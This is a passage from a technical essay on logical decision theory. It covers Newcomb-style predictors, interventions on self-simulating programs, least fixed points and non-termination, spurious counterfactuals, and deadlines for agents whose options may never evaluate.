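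Arbital gives a milder case of the same error, in which petting a cat is evidence that one already has a parasite but doesn't cause the infection. The causal calculation correctly recommends petting the cat, but it gives an expected payoff of $91 when the average result is $81. Arbital then discusses a repair in which the agent calculates a decision, notices which way it is leaning, updates its beliefs on that evidence, and repeats the process until nothing changes.

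The repair works in Newcomb's problem. Whatever the value of q, the agent's first calculation favours two boxes. If the agent knows that the predictor has run its code, it then sets q to 0, and the second calculation again favours two boxes, now with the correct payoff of $1,000. The agent reaches the total solution from the previous table by starting from a guess about the prediction, whereas Kleene's construction starts from ⊥.

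### A predictor that pays for its mistakes

The repair fails under a different payment rule. Suppose the predictor leaves box B empty whatever it forecasts, and afterwards pays $1,000,000 if its forecast was wrong. Box A still holds $1,000.

| | Prediction 1 | Prediction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Act 2 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the intervention replaces only the act, action 2 is better when x = 1 and action 1 is better when x = 2. The agent's equation is then the same as the self-opposer's, so it has no total solution. Neither row is higher in both columns, so the dominance check finds no dominant action.

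Changing the predictor also fails here, although it helped in Newcomb's problem. If we replace the predictor's call with any program that halts, the agent runs that program and returns 2 if the program returned 1, or 1 if it returned 2. So no program that this agent can run to the end predicts it correctly.

An agent that replaces every call doesn't have this difficulty. It compares the cells where the prediction matches the act, which pay $0 and $1,000, and takes both boxes. Giving up the million is sensible because a predictor that runs the agent's code can't be wrong about what the agent will do.

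An agent with a belief q also gets an answer at first. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000(1 − q) and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so two-boxing is better if q is above 0.4995. An agent that starts from q = 0.6 therefore leans towards two boxes. If it updates on this, q becomes 0 and one-boxing looks better. Updating on that makes q equal to 1, which favours two-boxing again, and the revisions never settle. Arbital argues that causal agents must either accept a mismatch between the consequences they imagine for their chosen action and the real ones, or sometimes go into an infinite loop. In this example, an agent that stops at q = 0.6 accepts the mismatch, and one that keeps revising goes into the loop.

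Some decision theorists would break the loop by having the agent randomise. If it takes one box with probability 0.4995, and the predictor's simulation uses its own independent random numbers, both actions are worth $500,500 on average. But Arbital points out that we can also suppose the predictor foresees a coin flip. The forecast is then always right, and the agent gets $0 or $1,000 each time, although it calculated that either action would be worth about half a million dollars.

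### Nested predictions

The regress was already a recognised problem when timeless decision theory was mostly unpublished. Yudkowsky's 2009 post *Timeless Decision Theory*, a list of open problems, describes it for two agents, A and B, who predict each other in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each wants to cooperate only if the other's cooperation depends on its own. A therefore has to predict how B's choice depends on B's prediction of how A's choice depends on B's, and so on, and B has to do the same for A.

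Yudkowsky knew two ways to avoid this regress. The first applies when agents reason symmetrically about a symmetrical problem. Each can expect the other to do the same as it does, so it has to compare only mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The second applies when the description of the problem already gives the other party's behaviour as a function of the agent's choice. This is true of Newcomb's problem and of Parfit's Hitchhiker, in which a driver who is good at detecting lies rescues a stranded traveller only if the traveller will pay on reaching town. Timeless decision theory worked only when the other party's decision was a function of one argument, the agent's own choice. Yudkowsky had no general solution for many agents with asymmetrical choices who all want their decisions to depend on how the others' decisions depend on theirs.

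A reply under the post defends the use of symmetry, arguing that unresolved regresses don't matter if one can prove that two computations have the same output because they have the same structure. Such a proof shows that the outputs are equal, but they may not be actions. Two simulating FairBots have the same structure, and their outputs are equal because both are ⊥. Symmetry allows an agent to treat both outputs as one variable and set it to C or D, but the agents return an action only if they decide this way instead of waiting for each other's simulations.

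*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) avoids the regress by how it frames the decision. An agent knows its own source code S and an input X, and has to choose an output. Dai observes that the answer can't be "Run S", because the question is what S should do. Instead, the agent looks inside a program P that represents the world, finds every place where P calls S with input X, and chooses the output that makes P run the way the agent prefers. This approach became known as updateless decision theory.

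In one of Dai's examples, an agent starts with $100 before a coin flip. After heads, someone asks it for the $100. After tails, it makes no choice, but it receives $10,000 if a function called Omega_Predict forecasts that it would have paid after heads. Suppose that Omega_Predict runs S on "heads". If the agent replaces every such call with "pay", it ends with $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. Replacing them with "refuse" gives $100 in both cases. If the agent replaces only the call for the request it actually faces, its balance after heads is $0 for paying or $100 for refusing, but calculating the balance after tails, and therefore the average, requires another run of S.

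An agent that replaces only the calls to itself that have the same input can still regress forever. A commenter under another post suggested passing the agent a player number, so that the same program could play both sides of a Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal payoffs. Suppose that agent(1) replaces calls to agent(1) and runs everything else. It then runs agent(2), which replaces calls to agent(2) and runs agent(1), so neither returns. Functional decision theory, in the formula on Arbital, chooses a policy, which assigns an action to every possible input, so it replaces the whole function and leaves no call to either player.

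Dai's agent relies on a "mathematical intuition" for the probabilities of how P would turn out, so it doesn't have to run what remains of P. Dai leaves the workings of this intuition open. Slepnev's agent instead searches for proofs of statements of the form "if agent() returns A, then world() returns U". It considers only proofs up to a fixed length, so that it always halts, and then returns the A with the highest U it has found.

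The proofs for Newcomb's problem are short. If agent() returns 1, then both calls return 1, so world() returns $1,000,000. The same argument with 2 gives $1,000. Neither proof requires inspecting the agent's code. The logic gives the same results as the method that replaces every call, because an assumption about a program's output applies wherever the program occurs.

### Finding the calls to replace

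*Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov 2010) changes one line of Slepnev's program so that the predictor calls agent2() instead of agent(). The two programs return the same output but may have nothing else in common. An agent that searches the code for its own name therefore finds only the physical act and replaces only that. A third version makes this even more tempting, because the program takes the agent's action as an explicit parameter while the call to agent2() is hidden in the line that fills the box.

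Nesov concludes that a problem statement shouldn't specify what depends on the agent. The agent has to work this out from its own definition and that of the world. Nesov describes it as starting out "nowhere and everywhere" and having to discover where its decision has effects. One commenter asked why replacing the visible call wasn't enough, and someone replied by pointing to the program with agent2(). Slepnev had conceded in an earlier exchange that proof search adds little to replacing every visible call, except that it can detect an agent2() that provably returns the same value.

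A serious objection to treating "replace every call" as a complete rule is that it doesn't specify which parts of the world are runs of the agent's computation. No method can find them all by matching outputs. Suppose the agent returns 1. For any program M, let Q be the program that runs M and then returns 1. Q has the same output as the agent exactly when M halts, so a method that could always tell whether two outputs match would solve the halting problem.

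Matching outputs would also be the wrong test. Suppose the predictor is the one-line program "return 1", which fills box B for everyone. An agent that treats it as a copy of itself calculates $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for two, so it takes one box. The two outputs match, but only because the agent assumed they would. An agent that treats the predictor's output as fixed takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

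A comment on Slepnev's post describes a similar trap, in which world() returns 1,000 if the agent returns 1, and 5 otherwise. If the agent believes that action 1 yields 1 and action 2 yields 5, it chooses action 2 and gets 5. Both beliefs are then true as "if … then" statements, the first because the agent does not take action 1. True conditionals about its own actions are therefore not enough to guide an agent's choice, and how it arrives at them matters.

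*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* (2012) proposes a stricter test. One module of its agent, the Simulator, runs a program for a limited number of steps and returns either its value or "unknown". Another, the Correlator, searches for proofs that two programs have the same output because their source code has a similar structure. The Correlator would not treat "return 1" as a copy of the agent, but it could miss Nesov's agent2(), which reaches the agent's answer in an entirely different way.

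Yudkowsky acknowledged this gap from the beginning. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists unfinished parts of the theory, including how to draw causal graphs for computations that are uncertainly correlated, or that reason about other computations without simulating them exactly. Arbital adds that even with a graph, the probability rules for causal models may not work for correlations more complicated than the same algorithm running in two places.

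Replacing only the act also requires the agent to know which call it is in. In the original world(), both calls run the same code with no input, so the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation or the physical agent. Suppose it replaces only the current call and assigns probability r to being the predictor's simulation. Returning 1 adds $1,000,000 to the payoff if the call is the simulation, and returning 2 adds $1,000 if it is the physical agent. The payoff is the sum of the two calls' contributions, so the other call doesn't affect the comparison and the agent doesn't have to run it.

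Returning 1 is better when 1,000,000r > 1,000(1 − r), that is, when r > 1/1001. An agent that considers both locations equally likely (r = 1/2) prefers one box by $499,500, even though it intervenes on only one call and doesn't assume that the other will match. The calculation assumes that a simulated run cares about the money the physical agent will receive. A simulated run that cared only about money it could spend itself would have no reason to return 1.

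## Should "it would never halt" count as a solution?

An agent may ask what would happen if it returned a given action and find that the altered program never returns, even though the intervention has already fixed the action. Whether this counts as an answer depends partly on what "would" means when there is no result. Logicians have defined it precisely in two ways for programs that may run forever.

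### Holding a variable fixed during a run

Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* (2017) defines interventions on programs instead of equations. The program is a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The tape stores the values of the variables, and the result of a run is whatever the tape contains when the machine halts. To set A to a, we first write a on the tape. Then we add a check before every instruction. If the instruction would write to A, the altered machine carries out the rest of it but leaves A unchanged, so A keeps the value a throughout the run.

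Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, built a logic on this definition, with two conditionals:

- [a]b is true if *every* halting run of the altered machine ends with b true.
- ⟨a⟩b is true if *some* halting run of the altered machine ends with b true.

A nondeterministic machine may have several runs because it can choose between steps, but a deterministic machine has only one. For a deterministic machine, [a]b means that the altered machine either never halts or halts with b true, and ⟨a⟩b means that it halts with b true. This matches the distinction programmers make between partial correctness (any result is right) and total correctness (there is a result and it is right). Either conditional can express the other, because ⟨a⟩b is true exactly when [a](not b) is false. We can express non-termination by taking b to be a contradiction. No run ends with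 a contradiction true, so [a]b is then true only if no run halts.

Two axioms connect the conditionals:

- **F:** if ⟨a⟩b, then [a]b.
- **D:** if [a]b, then ⟨a⟩b.

F holds for deterministic machines, since whatever is true of one halting run is true of all of them. A machine that can end with either C or D violates it. D holds for machines that halt on every input and under every intervention. One infinite loop is enough to violate it, because [a]b is then true only because no run ends with b false. Ibeling and Icard proved that a few basic rules give exactly the laws that hold for all machines. Adding F gives the laws for deterministic machines, adding D gives the laws for machines that always halt, and adding both gives the laws for deterministic machines that always halt.

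Stated in terms of [a] alone, axiom F requires at least one of [a]b and [a](not b) to be true, and axiom D allows at most one to be true. A deterministic program that loops after do(a) obeys F and breaks D.

No method can decide in general whether ⟨a⟩b is true, provided that a and b are compatible. Ibeling and Icard derive this from a general theorem about programs, but it can also be shown directly. Given any program M, we can write another program that runs M on variables that a and b don't mention, then writes values that make b true. After the intervention, this program ends with b true exactly when M halts, so a method for deciding ⟨a⟩b would solve the halting problem. The conditional [a]b is harder to confirm by experiment than ⟨a⟩b, since it may be true only because the altered program loops, and no amount of running will show this.

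By contrast, we can decide whether a given combination of such statements is true of at least one machine. Ibeling and Icard show that this problem is NP-complete, so it is no harder than the same problem for ordinary propositional logic. Their proof relies on the fact that programs can detect interventions. A program can try to flip a variable and check whether it changed. If it didn't, an intervention is holding it fixed. So a short program can satisfy any consistent combination of statements by detecting which variables are fixed and running a separate branch for each case.

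### Bea and Cam

Composition, one of the laws that least fixed points obey, fails for these machines. In Icard's example, Alf has two neighbours, Bea and Cam. If Alf is in trouble, each wants to help unless the other is already helping. Each looks once to see whether the other is on the way, and then never checks again. With the variables renamed, the program is:

```
if trouble = 1 and cam_goes = 0 then bea_plans := 1
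if trouble = 1 and bea_goes = 0 then cam_plans := 1
bea_goes := bea_plans
cam_goes := cam_plans
```

All variables start at 0. If we set *trouble* to 1, both tests succeed, both neighbours make plans, and both go. If we set both *trouble* and *bea_goes* to 1, Cam sees Bea on the way, makes no plan and stays at home. Composition requires Cam to go, because fixing Bea's action at the value it takes anyway should change nothing.

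The law fails because the machine overwrites *bea_goes*. In the first run, its value is 0 when Cam looks and 1 at the end, whereas the second intervention holds it at 1 throughout. If we read the same program as equations, each neighbour goes exactly when the other doesn't. In each of the two solutions, one neighbour goes and the other stays, and the least fixed point is ⊥ for both neighbours. The machine halts with both going, which isn't a solution to the equations.

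Ibeling and Icard point out that separate variables for earlier and later times would remove the problem, but they think requiring them is too strict. Self-simulating programs already have this separation. Each call has its own output, which it returns once and never revises, so the least fixed point matches the run.

### What the two conditionals tell an agent

Suppose an agent can take action 1, which pays $10, or action 2, which pays $100 if the self-copier returns C and $0 if it returns D. After do(2), the program waits for the self-copier and never halts.

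"Action 2 would yield $100" is then true in the first sense, [2]($100), but so are "action 2 would yield $0" and "action 2 would yield a million dollars". All three are false in the second sense, ⟨2⟩. An agent that looks for the highest payoff it can establish in the first sense has no reason to stop at $100, and whatever figure it settles on, it takes action 2 and waits forever. In the second sense, it can establish only the $10 payoff for action 1.

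Negative statements need the same care. An agent might accept any action for which "it would cause a loss" is false. In the second sense, this statement is false of action 2, so the agent would accept that action even though it loops. A safer rule would require the altered program to halt without a loss.

Ibeling and Icard have used both readings. They gloss [a]b as "if a were true, then b would be true", but Icard had earlier checked whether the altered program halts with the consequent true. Ibeling also took ⟨a⟩b as the basic conditional in *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (2018). For a deterministic program that always halts, F and D together make the two readings equivalent. For decisions, the reading that requires halting seems better, since a payoff that never arrives shouldn't count in an action's favour.

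### The five-and-ten problem

True but useless conditionals can also mislead agents in worlds where everything halts. The standard example is the five-and-ten problem. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains it with an agent that may take either $5 or $10. The agent knows its own code and the code of its world, which pays whatever the agent returns. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I return 5, I get x dollars, and if I return 10, I get y dollars". If it finds one with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise, it returns 10.

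Surprisingly, if the agent searches long enough, it takes the $5. Let P be the statement "if I return 5, I get $5, and if I return 10, I get $0". Suppose P has a proof. Then the agent finds it and returns 5. This makes P true, because the first half describes what happens and the second half has a false if-clause. So the agent's own proof system can prove that if P has a proof, P is true. By Löb's theorem, P does have a proof, so the agent finds it and takes the $5.

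LessWrong's *Spurious Counterfactuals* calls such self-fulfilling low evaluations "spurious counterfactuals." Making the agent slightly uncertain about its action doesn't reliably help, because a conditional can be well defined and still be a bad guide. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always goes left and could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It goes left because it expects that going right would mean it had gone insane, with many other bad consequences.

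A known repair makes the agent first search for a proof that it won't take some action and, if it finds one, take that action immediately. If its proof system proves only truths, it never finds such a proof, so no false if-clause can produce a spurious result. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) proves that, for a simple class of agents, only search strategies equivalent to this repair guarantee the best available payoff. But Benson-Tilsen finds the repair unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge.

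Non-termination makes statements vacuously true for a different reason than in the five-and-ten problem, where "if I return 10, I get $0" is true because the agent doesn't return 10. The forum post *Decision Theories* notes that an agent can prove spurious conditionals only about actions it doesn't take. In the self-copier example, the agent can take action 2 because [2]($100) is true, and the statement stays true while the agent waits. An ordinary "if … then" statement would be false in that case.

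The remedies differ too. Intervention solves the five-and-ten problem, since do(10) replaces the agent's output with 10 and the world pays $10. It doesn't solve the problem with action 2, because the loop appears after the intervention. The repair with proofs doesn't help either, because the agent has no proof that it won't take action 2, and taking action 2 won't make the self-copier return.

### Three conventions

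When an altered system has no ordinary result, theorists can treat every statement about what would happen as vacuously true, accept ⊥ as the result, or reject the question.

The first convention covers two different ideas, an equation without a solution and a program without a halting run. For equations, [a]b means that b is true in every solution after the intervention a, and ⟨a⟩b means that b is true in some solution. As *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) explains, ⟨a⟩true holds exactly when a solution exists. The table shows whether "x would be C" is true for each of four equations the intervention could leave for x, counting only C and D as possible solutions.

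| Altered equation | Every solution | Some solution | Every halting run | Some halting run | Least fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copier | false | true | true | false | ⊥ |
| Self-opposer | true | false | true | false | ⊥ |
| Self-ignorer (waits for its copy) | true | true | true | false | ⊥ |
| x = C | true | true | true | true | true |

For the self-copier, the equations and the program give opposite answers under both readings. The equations have two solutions, so a claim that x has one of those values is true in some solution but not in every solution. The program has no halting runs, so the same claim is vacuously true of every halting run, but there is no halting run in which it is true. The first two rows would be the same for "x would be D".

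Under the second convention, the statement has no truth value either, because testing whether x is C means waiting for x. Someone who has solved the equations can tell from outside that x isn't C, which makes "x would be C" false, as in the column for "some halting run". But no program can always determine this, and leaving the statement undefined limits us to what a run can show.

*On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019) in effect adopts the third convention. It considers only programs that have a solution under every computable intervention, so each variable eventually gets a value. The machine itself may still run forever, since there may be infinitely many variables to fill in. No variable can change once the machine has written it. The paper also requires that fixing a variable at the value it would have had anyway changes nothing, and that influences always run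 forward in time. Under these conditions, programs support exactly the same conditionals as computable acyclic equations, so composition and reversibility hold again.

The restriction is reasonable for a theory of ordinary causes, but here it rejects too much. Without an intervention, the two FairBots have no solution of this kind, since neither ever returns. Yet "if the first FairBot returned C, the second would return C" is clearly true, because do(x = C) removes the loop. A milder restriction would reject only questions whose altered program gives no result, but no algorithm could always identify those questions, since that would require solving the halting problem.

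A commenter on *Decision Theories* thinks that games between programs with access to each other's code are ill-posed for another reason: a player's way of deciding should lie outside the game. Whatever decision theory a program uses, an opponent can punish programs that use it. One reply is that an opponent trying to maximise its own payoff wouldn't do this. The commenter's objection is about access to source code, so it applies equally to games in which every program halts.

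### Does ⊥ answer the question?

The argument for accepting ⊥ as a solution is that monotone equations still have exactly one least fixed point after any intervention. Every question therefore has exactly one answer, and that answer matches what the machine would do.

Critics can object that giving both the self-copier and the self-opposer the value ⊥ hides the difference between them. Demski and Garrabrant describe a situation where this difference matters, in which a predictor tells an agent what it has predicted the agent will do. If the agent always does the opposite, no accurate predictor can announce a prediction, so the situation can't arise. If the agent always does as predicted, either announcement would be accurate, and the predictor controls the agent by choosing between them. Since an accurate prediction has to equal the action, the first agent gives the self-opposer's equation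 and the second gives the self-copier's.

However, the value is ⊥ for both agents only if the predictor finds its prediction by running the agent. If the predictor announces C without running the agent, its equation is p = C. The obedient agent then returns C, and the contrary agent returns D, which makes the prediction wrong. So the least fixed point distinguishes the two agents once the equations describe how the predictor chooses. Until then, an analyst can record alongside ⊥ that both actions are consistent for the obedient agent and neither is for the contrary agent.

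It may seem more troubling that the least fixed point can be ⊥ even when there is exactly one total solution. This happens in Newcomb's problem for the agent that intervenes on its act alone and waits for both payoffs, whose only total solution is two-boxing. Two-boxing is the only consistent outcome in which the program returns, but it isn't what would happen, because the program doesn't return.

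This reply depends on what the equations describe. Ibeling and Icard note that cyclic equations can describe the equilibrium of an underlying process, which a program that generates the values may be unable to capture. Suppose a price depends on demand and demand depends on the price. A real market may settle at the equations' only solution, but a program that computes each quantity by first calling the other runs forever. The value ⊥ then correctly describes the program but not the market. To predict the market, we would need equations for how it adjusts. For a self-simulating program, we want to predict the computation itself, so the objection has much less force.

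The value ⊥ depends on what a program does, including what it waits for, which answers a further worry that ⊥ depends on how someone wrote the code. The worry arises because, in Newcomb's problem, an agent that checks for dominance returns 2, while one that waits for both payoffs has the value ⊥, although both prefer two boxes whenever they can compare the payoffs. Decision theorists usually want such details not to matter. Benson-Tilsen, for instance, assumes that any two agents that return the same action in a world get the same utility there. But these two agents don't return the same action, because one of them returns nothing. Within one programming language, replacing part of a program with another part that has the same meaning never changes the value of the whole.

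The worry is more serious for interventions on machines that can overwrite their variables. Suppose a program returns 1 in an ordinary run, but early in its code it tries to flip the variable that holds its output. If the variable doesn't change, the program loops forever. Otherwise it restores the variable and continues. Any intervention on the output holds that variable fixed and so causes a loop, even do(output = 1). We would have to say that if the program returned the action it actually returns, it would never halt. The loop shows only that the code contains a trap for interventions. Least fixed points of equations can't behave this way, because setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. Ibeling and Icard's later restrictions also exclude the trap. An agent should therefore derive "it would never halt" from least fixed points of equations, or from programs that write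 each output only once.

The hardest objection to answer is that ⊥ doesn't name an outcome. To compare two actions, an agent needs to know how good their results would be, and "no output so far, and perhaps never" can't be assigned a payoff. Conditional probability has a similar problem. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent certain it won't take an action has to divide zero by zero to find that action's expected utility. They treat this as a failure of the method.

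Adding a time limit and a default action would force every program to end. A commenter on *Decision Theories* grants this but thinks it is usually better to keep a program's failure distinct from its other actions. That seems right. If a time limit made the program pay $0 after do(2), "action 2 would yield $0" would be true of the program with the limit, but it wouldn't show that the original program pays $0. Using ⊥ for the original program's result at least distinguishes it from a payment of $0. But ⊥ only describes what the program would return, and an agent also needs some measure of how good that result would be before it can rank the action.

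### A defined choice with an undefined payoff

Some of logical decision theorists' commitments favor accepting ⊥, although they also hold that a rational choice is never undefined, which may look like a reason to reject it. Arbital argues that worlds in which an agent acts differently don't exist, so a description of them can't be true or false according to whether it matches them. The agent may therefore evaluate the actions it doesn't take in whatever way makes it richest, but what it imagines for the action it *does* take should match reality.

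Suppose both actions now lead to the self-copier, so either one pays $100 or $0 depending on what the self-copier returns. Whatever the agent chooses, no payment ever arrives. If the agent's expectation has to match reality, ⊥ is the only accurate value for the payoff. The agent's choice can still be defined, since a program whose only line is "return 1" makes a definite choice in this world.

So the agent's action and the payoff of an action are different variables, and the principle that a choice is never undefined applies only to the action. In the earlier example, where action 1 pays $10, an agent could return 1 even though the payoff of action 2 is ⊥. It fails to return 1 only if it waits for both payoffs before choosing.

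Existing models often rely on assumptions to guarantee that the agent's choice is defined. Benson-Tilsen's agent can consult an oracle that always reports correctly whether a statement has a proof, so its search never runs forever. The world has a stronger oracle and can return a utility even if the agent doesn't halt. No actual program has either oracle. A real agent can limit the length of its search, but then it may miss the proofs it needs. Logical decision theory also lacks a complete account of counterpossibles, so the claim that rational choice is never undefined is better understood as a requirement on a finished theory than as a proven result.

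## What can an agent do with an option whose value is undefined?

No program can return a payoff of exactly 0 when an agent hangs (runs forever without returning anything) and 1 when it answers. This is a problem for the obvious way to rate an action with an undefined payoff, which is to give it 0 because no payoff ever arrives.

### The monotonicity limit

Let x be the agent's output, with values in {⊥, C, D}. Let g be a program that runs the agent, waits for its output and computes a payoff g(x). Such a program is monotone, and every monotone function on a flat domain is either strict or constant. If g(⊥) is a number v, then g isn't strict, so g(C) = g(D) = v. A program that gives a definite payoff when the agent hangs therefore gives the same payoff for every output.

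A program can pay 1 for an answer only if its payoff is undefined when no answer comes, so it can't fine an agent for hanging or even record a zero. Suppose the agent's owner has an empty bank account, and a program will deposit $1 when the agent returns. Another program can report the balance at noon, because that depends on how fast the agent runs as well as on what it returns. But no program can always report the final balance, because it would have to determine whether a payment was still to come. Reading the agent's source code doesn't remove the limit, because a program that paid 0 to every agent that hangs and 1 to every agent that halts would solve the halting problem.

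A utility function doesn't have to be a program, though. The owner can define h(⊥) = 0 and h(C) = h(D) = 1, and use h to judge how well the agent did. But if the agent's own equations contain h, they may have no solution. Suppose the agent learns its payoff u = h(x), hangs if u is 1, and returns C if u is 0. If x is ⊥, then u is 0, so the agent returns C. If x is C or D, then u is 1, so the agent hangs. No value of x, including ⊥, satisfies these equations. This can happen because h isn't monotone. The owner can safely assign 0 to ⊥ only if nothing in the model depends on that assignment.

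### Agents with a halting oracle

A *halting oracle* is an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any ordinary program halts. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) describes an agent that has one and uses updateless decision theory. The agent checks with the oracle whether Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves statements of the form "if the agent returns a, the payoff is u". It also follows the rule from the previous section that if PA proves it won't take some action, it takes that action at once.

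Suppose that action 1 pays $5 and action 2 leads to an obvious endless loop. PA then proves that if the agent returns 2, there is no payoff. If PA also proved "if the agent returns 2, the payoff is u" for some number u, it would prove that the agent doesn't return 2. But the agent's rule ensures that PA never proves that, provided that PA proves only truths. So the statement about u has no proof for any u, and the oracle reports this.

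Slepnev's algorithm gives up at this point, with the instruction to "break down and cry". A commenter proposed rating an action 0 unless its payoff is provably positive, which would lead the agent to take the $5. But this also rates a certain loss 0, so the agent can't distinguish losing $5 from looping forever. Slepnev agreed that a variation of this kind would work, but was uncomfortable calling the agent optimal in a world where some actions have no provable payoff.

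The oracle removes one arbitrary feature of the earlier proof-searching agent, its limit on the length of proofs. Slepnev calls that limit "a magic constant" because nothing in the world's code determines it. But no computer can run an agent that has the oracle. The oracle also can't answer every question about programs that call it, for the same reason that no ordinary program can decide halting for all ordinary programs. Slepnev's agent avoids this problem because it uses the oracle only to check whether a search through proofs would succeed. That search is an ordinary program, even though the proofs are about an agent with an oracle.

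For such an agent's payoff to depend on whether it hangs, the world needs a stronger oracle, like the one Benson-Tilsen gives it, that can tell whether programs that call the first oracle hang. The world can then set the payoff to 0 if the agent hangs and 1 if it answers. But programs that call the stronger oracle can hang too, and detecting that in every case would take a third oracle.

### A sure 5 against an option that never evaluates

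Suppose action 1 has a payoff of 5, and a program that never returns calculates the payoff of action 2. An agent that waits for both payoffs before comparing them hangs. An agent that runs the two calculations in parallel, one step of each at a time, gets the 5 almost immediately, but it still can't act if it must always find the maximum. If choose(5, ⊥) were 1, monotonicity would make choose(5, 10) equal to 1 as well, so the agent would choose action 1 even when action 2 had a payoff of 10.

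The agent can stop calculating the value of action 2 if it knows that no payoff exceeds 5. Returning action 1 is then correct whatever that calculation would give, provided that the agent may break ties in favour of action 1. If the agent doesn't know this at the start, but the calculation produces a shrinking upper bound instead of a single final number, the agent can stop as soon as the bound reaches 5.

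The agent can also stop if it is willing to accept any payoff of at least 5. If this rule treats the two actions alike, the agent should return 1 for the payoffs (5, ⊥) and 2 for the payoffs (⊥, 5). Monotonicity would then require its output for (5, 5) to be at or above both 1 and 2, and no such output exists. An agent that takes whichever action reaches 5 first does return an answer, but the answer depends on the speed of the calculations as well as on the payoffs. A predictor that ran the same code with a different schedule could therefore get a different answer. The agent can avoid this by always checking action 1 first, but then it hangs if the payoff of action 1 is undefined.

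| Rule | Payoffs 5 and ⊥ | Payoffs 5 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for both and take the higher | hangs | action 2 |
| Run both in parallel and take the maximum | hangs | action 2 |
| The same, knowing that no payoff exceeds 5 | action 1 | can't occur |
| Check action 1 first and accept at least 5 | action 1 | action 1 |

An agent can also act on a belief about the missing value. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, considers a choice between $100 and a payoff that is hard to compute, such as $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent knows the rule but not which payoff it implies, so Lipman treats the payoff as uncertain. The agent can choose at once or compute further. Lipman allows procedures that may run forever because no algorithm can identify all of them, so one shouldn't assume that the agent can.

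In the example with the sure 5, suppose the agent thinks that action 2 pays 10 with probability r and otherwise never pays. If its utility function assigns 0 to never being paid, action 2 is worth 10r. The agent can then decide without running the calculation, and it takes the 5 whenever r is below one half.

But then it may have to decide how much effort to spend on estimating r, how much to spend on that decision, and so on. Lipman looks for a set of options that already includes every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about those options. Such a set is a fixed point, and the obvious way to build it is to add one level of deliberation at a time. In general, the union of all the finite levels isn't a fixed point, because some procedures use computations from every level. Adding a level isn't a continuous operation, which is also why the arctan example in the second section failed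 to reach its fixed point. Lipman proves that continuing the construction beyond all the finite levels eventually reaches one.

### Deadlines and defaults

A deadline gives every option a value. The agent runs each calculation for at most N steps and uses a default rating w if the calculation hasn't finished. If w is 0, the agent takes the sure 5. If w is 7, it takes action 2 and is never paid. An option whose calculation never finishes is rated w whatever N is, but N matters when the calculation is merely slow. If action 2 instead pays 10 after a calculation of k steps, an agent with w = 0 takes it only if N is at least k.

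For a self-simulating program, the deadline gives the recursion a base case. Suppose the self-opposer runs its copy for at most N steps and, if the copy hasn't finished, assumes it would return D. The copy has the same code, so it also needs more than N steps. The program therefore assumes D and returns C. The copy would also have returned C if it had been allowed to finish, so the assumption was false.

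When two programs simulate each other, the one with the shorter limit can determine the outcome. For example, one FairBot might default to C if its simulation hasn't finished after 1,000 steps, while the other defaults to D after a million steps. Neither can finish until one of the limits expires. The first FairBot reaches its limit and returns C. The second has enough time to simulate this, so it also returns C. If we swap the limits but keep the defaults, both programs defect.

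The forum post *Simulation argument meets decision theory* describes a computer that may simulate the person playing against it. One commenter suspects that this is the halting problem in disguise. Another proposes a five-second deadline, after which the computer chops off the player's head. The first commenter objects that this changes the question from what one should do to what one should do when certain kinds of analysis are forbidden. The player also cannot avoid only the lines of reasoning that would never end, since identifying them is itself the halting problem, so the player would have to avoid many harmless ones too. The second commenter replies that decisions under time limits are worth studying.

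What an agent can do with an undefined option seems to depend on where the deadline comes from. If a shop closes at six, a customer who is still thinking at six buys nothing, and a description of the problem would be incomplete without this fact. A physical agent always does something, even if it only stands still. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that never stops calculating takes neither box and gets nothing. In such cases, the deadline and the default outcome are part of the original problem. If nothing in the world sets a limit, a programmer who adds one has changed the problem. Lipman calls such a bound "rather artificial", since there is usually time for one more computation.

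Standing still doesn't break the monotonicity limit either, because a camera can show only that the agent hasn't moved yet, not that it never will.

Discounting payoffs by running time can replace the fixed limit. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, multiplies the payoff of a program that runs for t steps by δᵗ, where δ is slightly below 1. Fortnow suggests δ = 1 − 10⁻¹², so running for a million steps reduces the payoff by about a millionth. The discounted payoff approaches 0 as t grows, which makes 0 a natural value for a program that never halts.

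Discounting alone doesn't tell the agent when to stop, however. Suppose it can take the 5 now or wait one more step, with a chance h that the other calculation finishes and shows a payoff of 10. Waiting for that step is worth

δ(10h + 5(1 − h)) = 5δ(1 + h),

which is more than 5 when h is above (1 − δ)/δ, or about one in a trillion. The comparison is the same at every step, so an agent whose estimate of h never falls below this level waits forever. If its estimate keeps falling as the silence continues, it stops when h drops below the threshold. The deadline then follows from the agent's beliefs and its cost of time, which is better than choosing a number of steps arbitrarily. But a badly mistaken belief can still make the agent wait forever.

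### Programs that never halt in games

In games between programs, the rules must specify what happens when a program doesn't return an action. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) avoids this problem by allowing only programs without loops, which always halt. CliqueBot is permitted, so cooperation is still possible. For languages with loops, Tennenholtz would require every program to reach an action whatever the other players submit. A program that breaks the rules earns its owner a very low payoff and everyone else a very high one.

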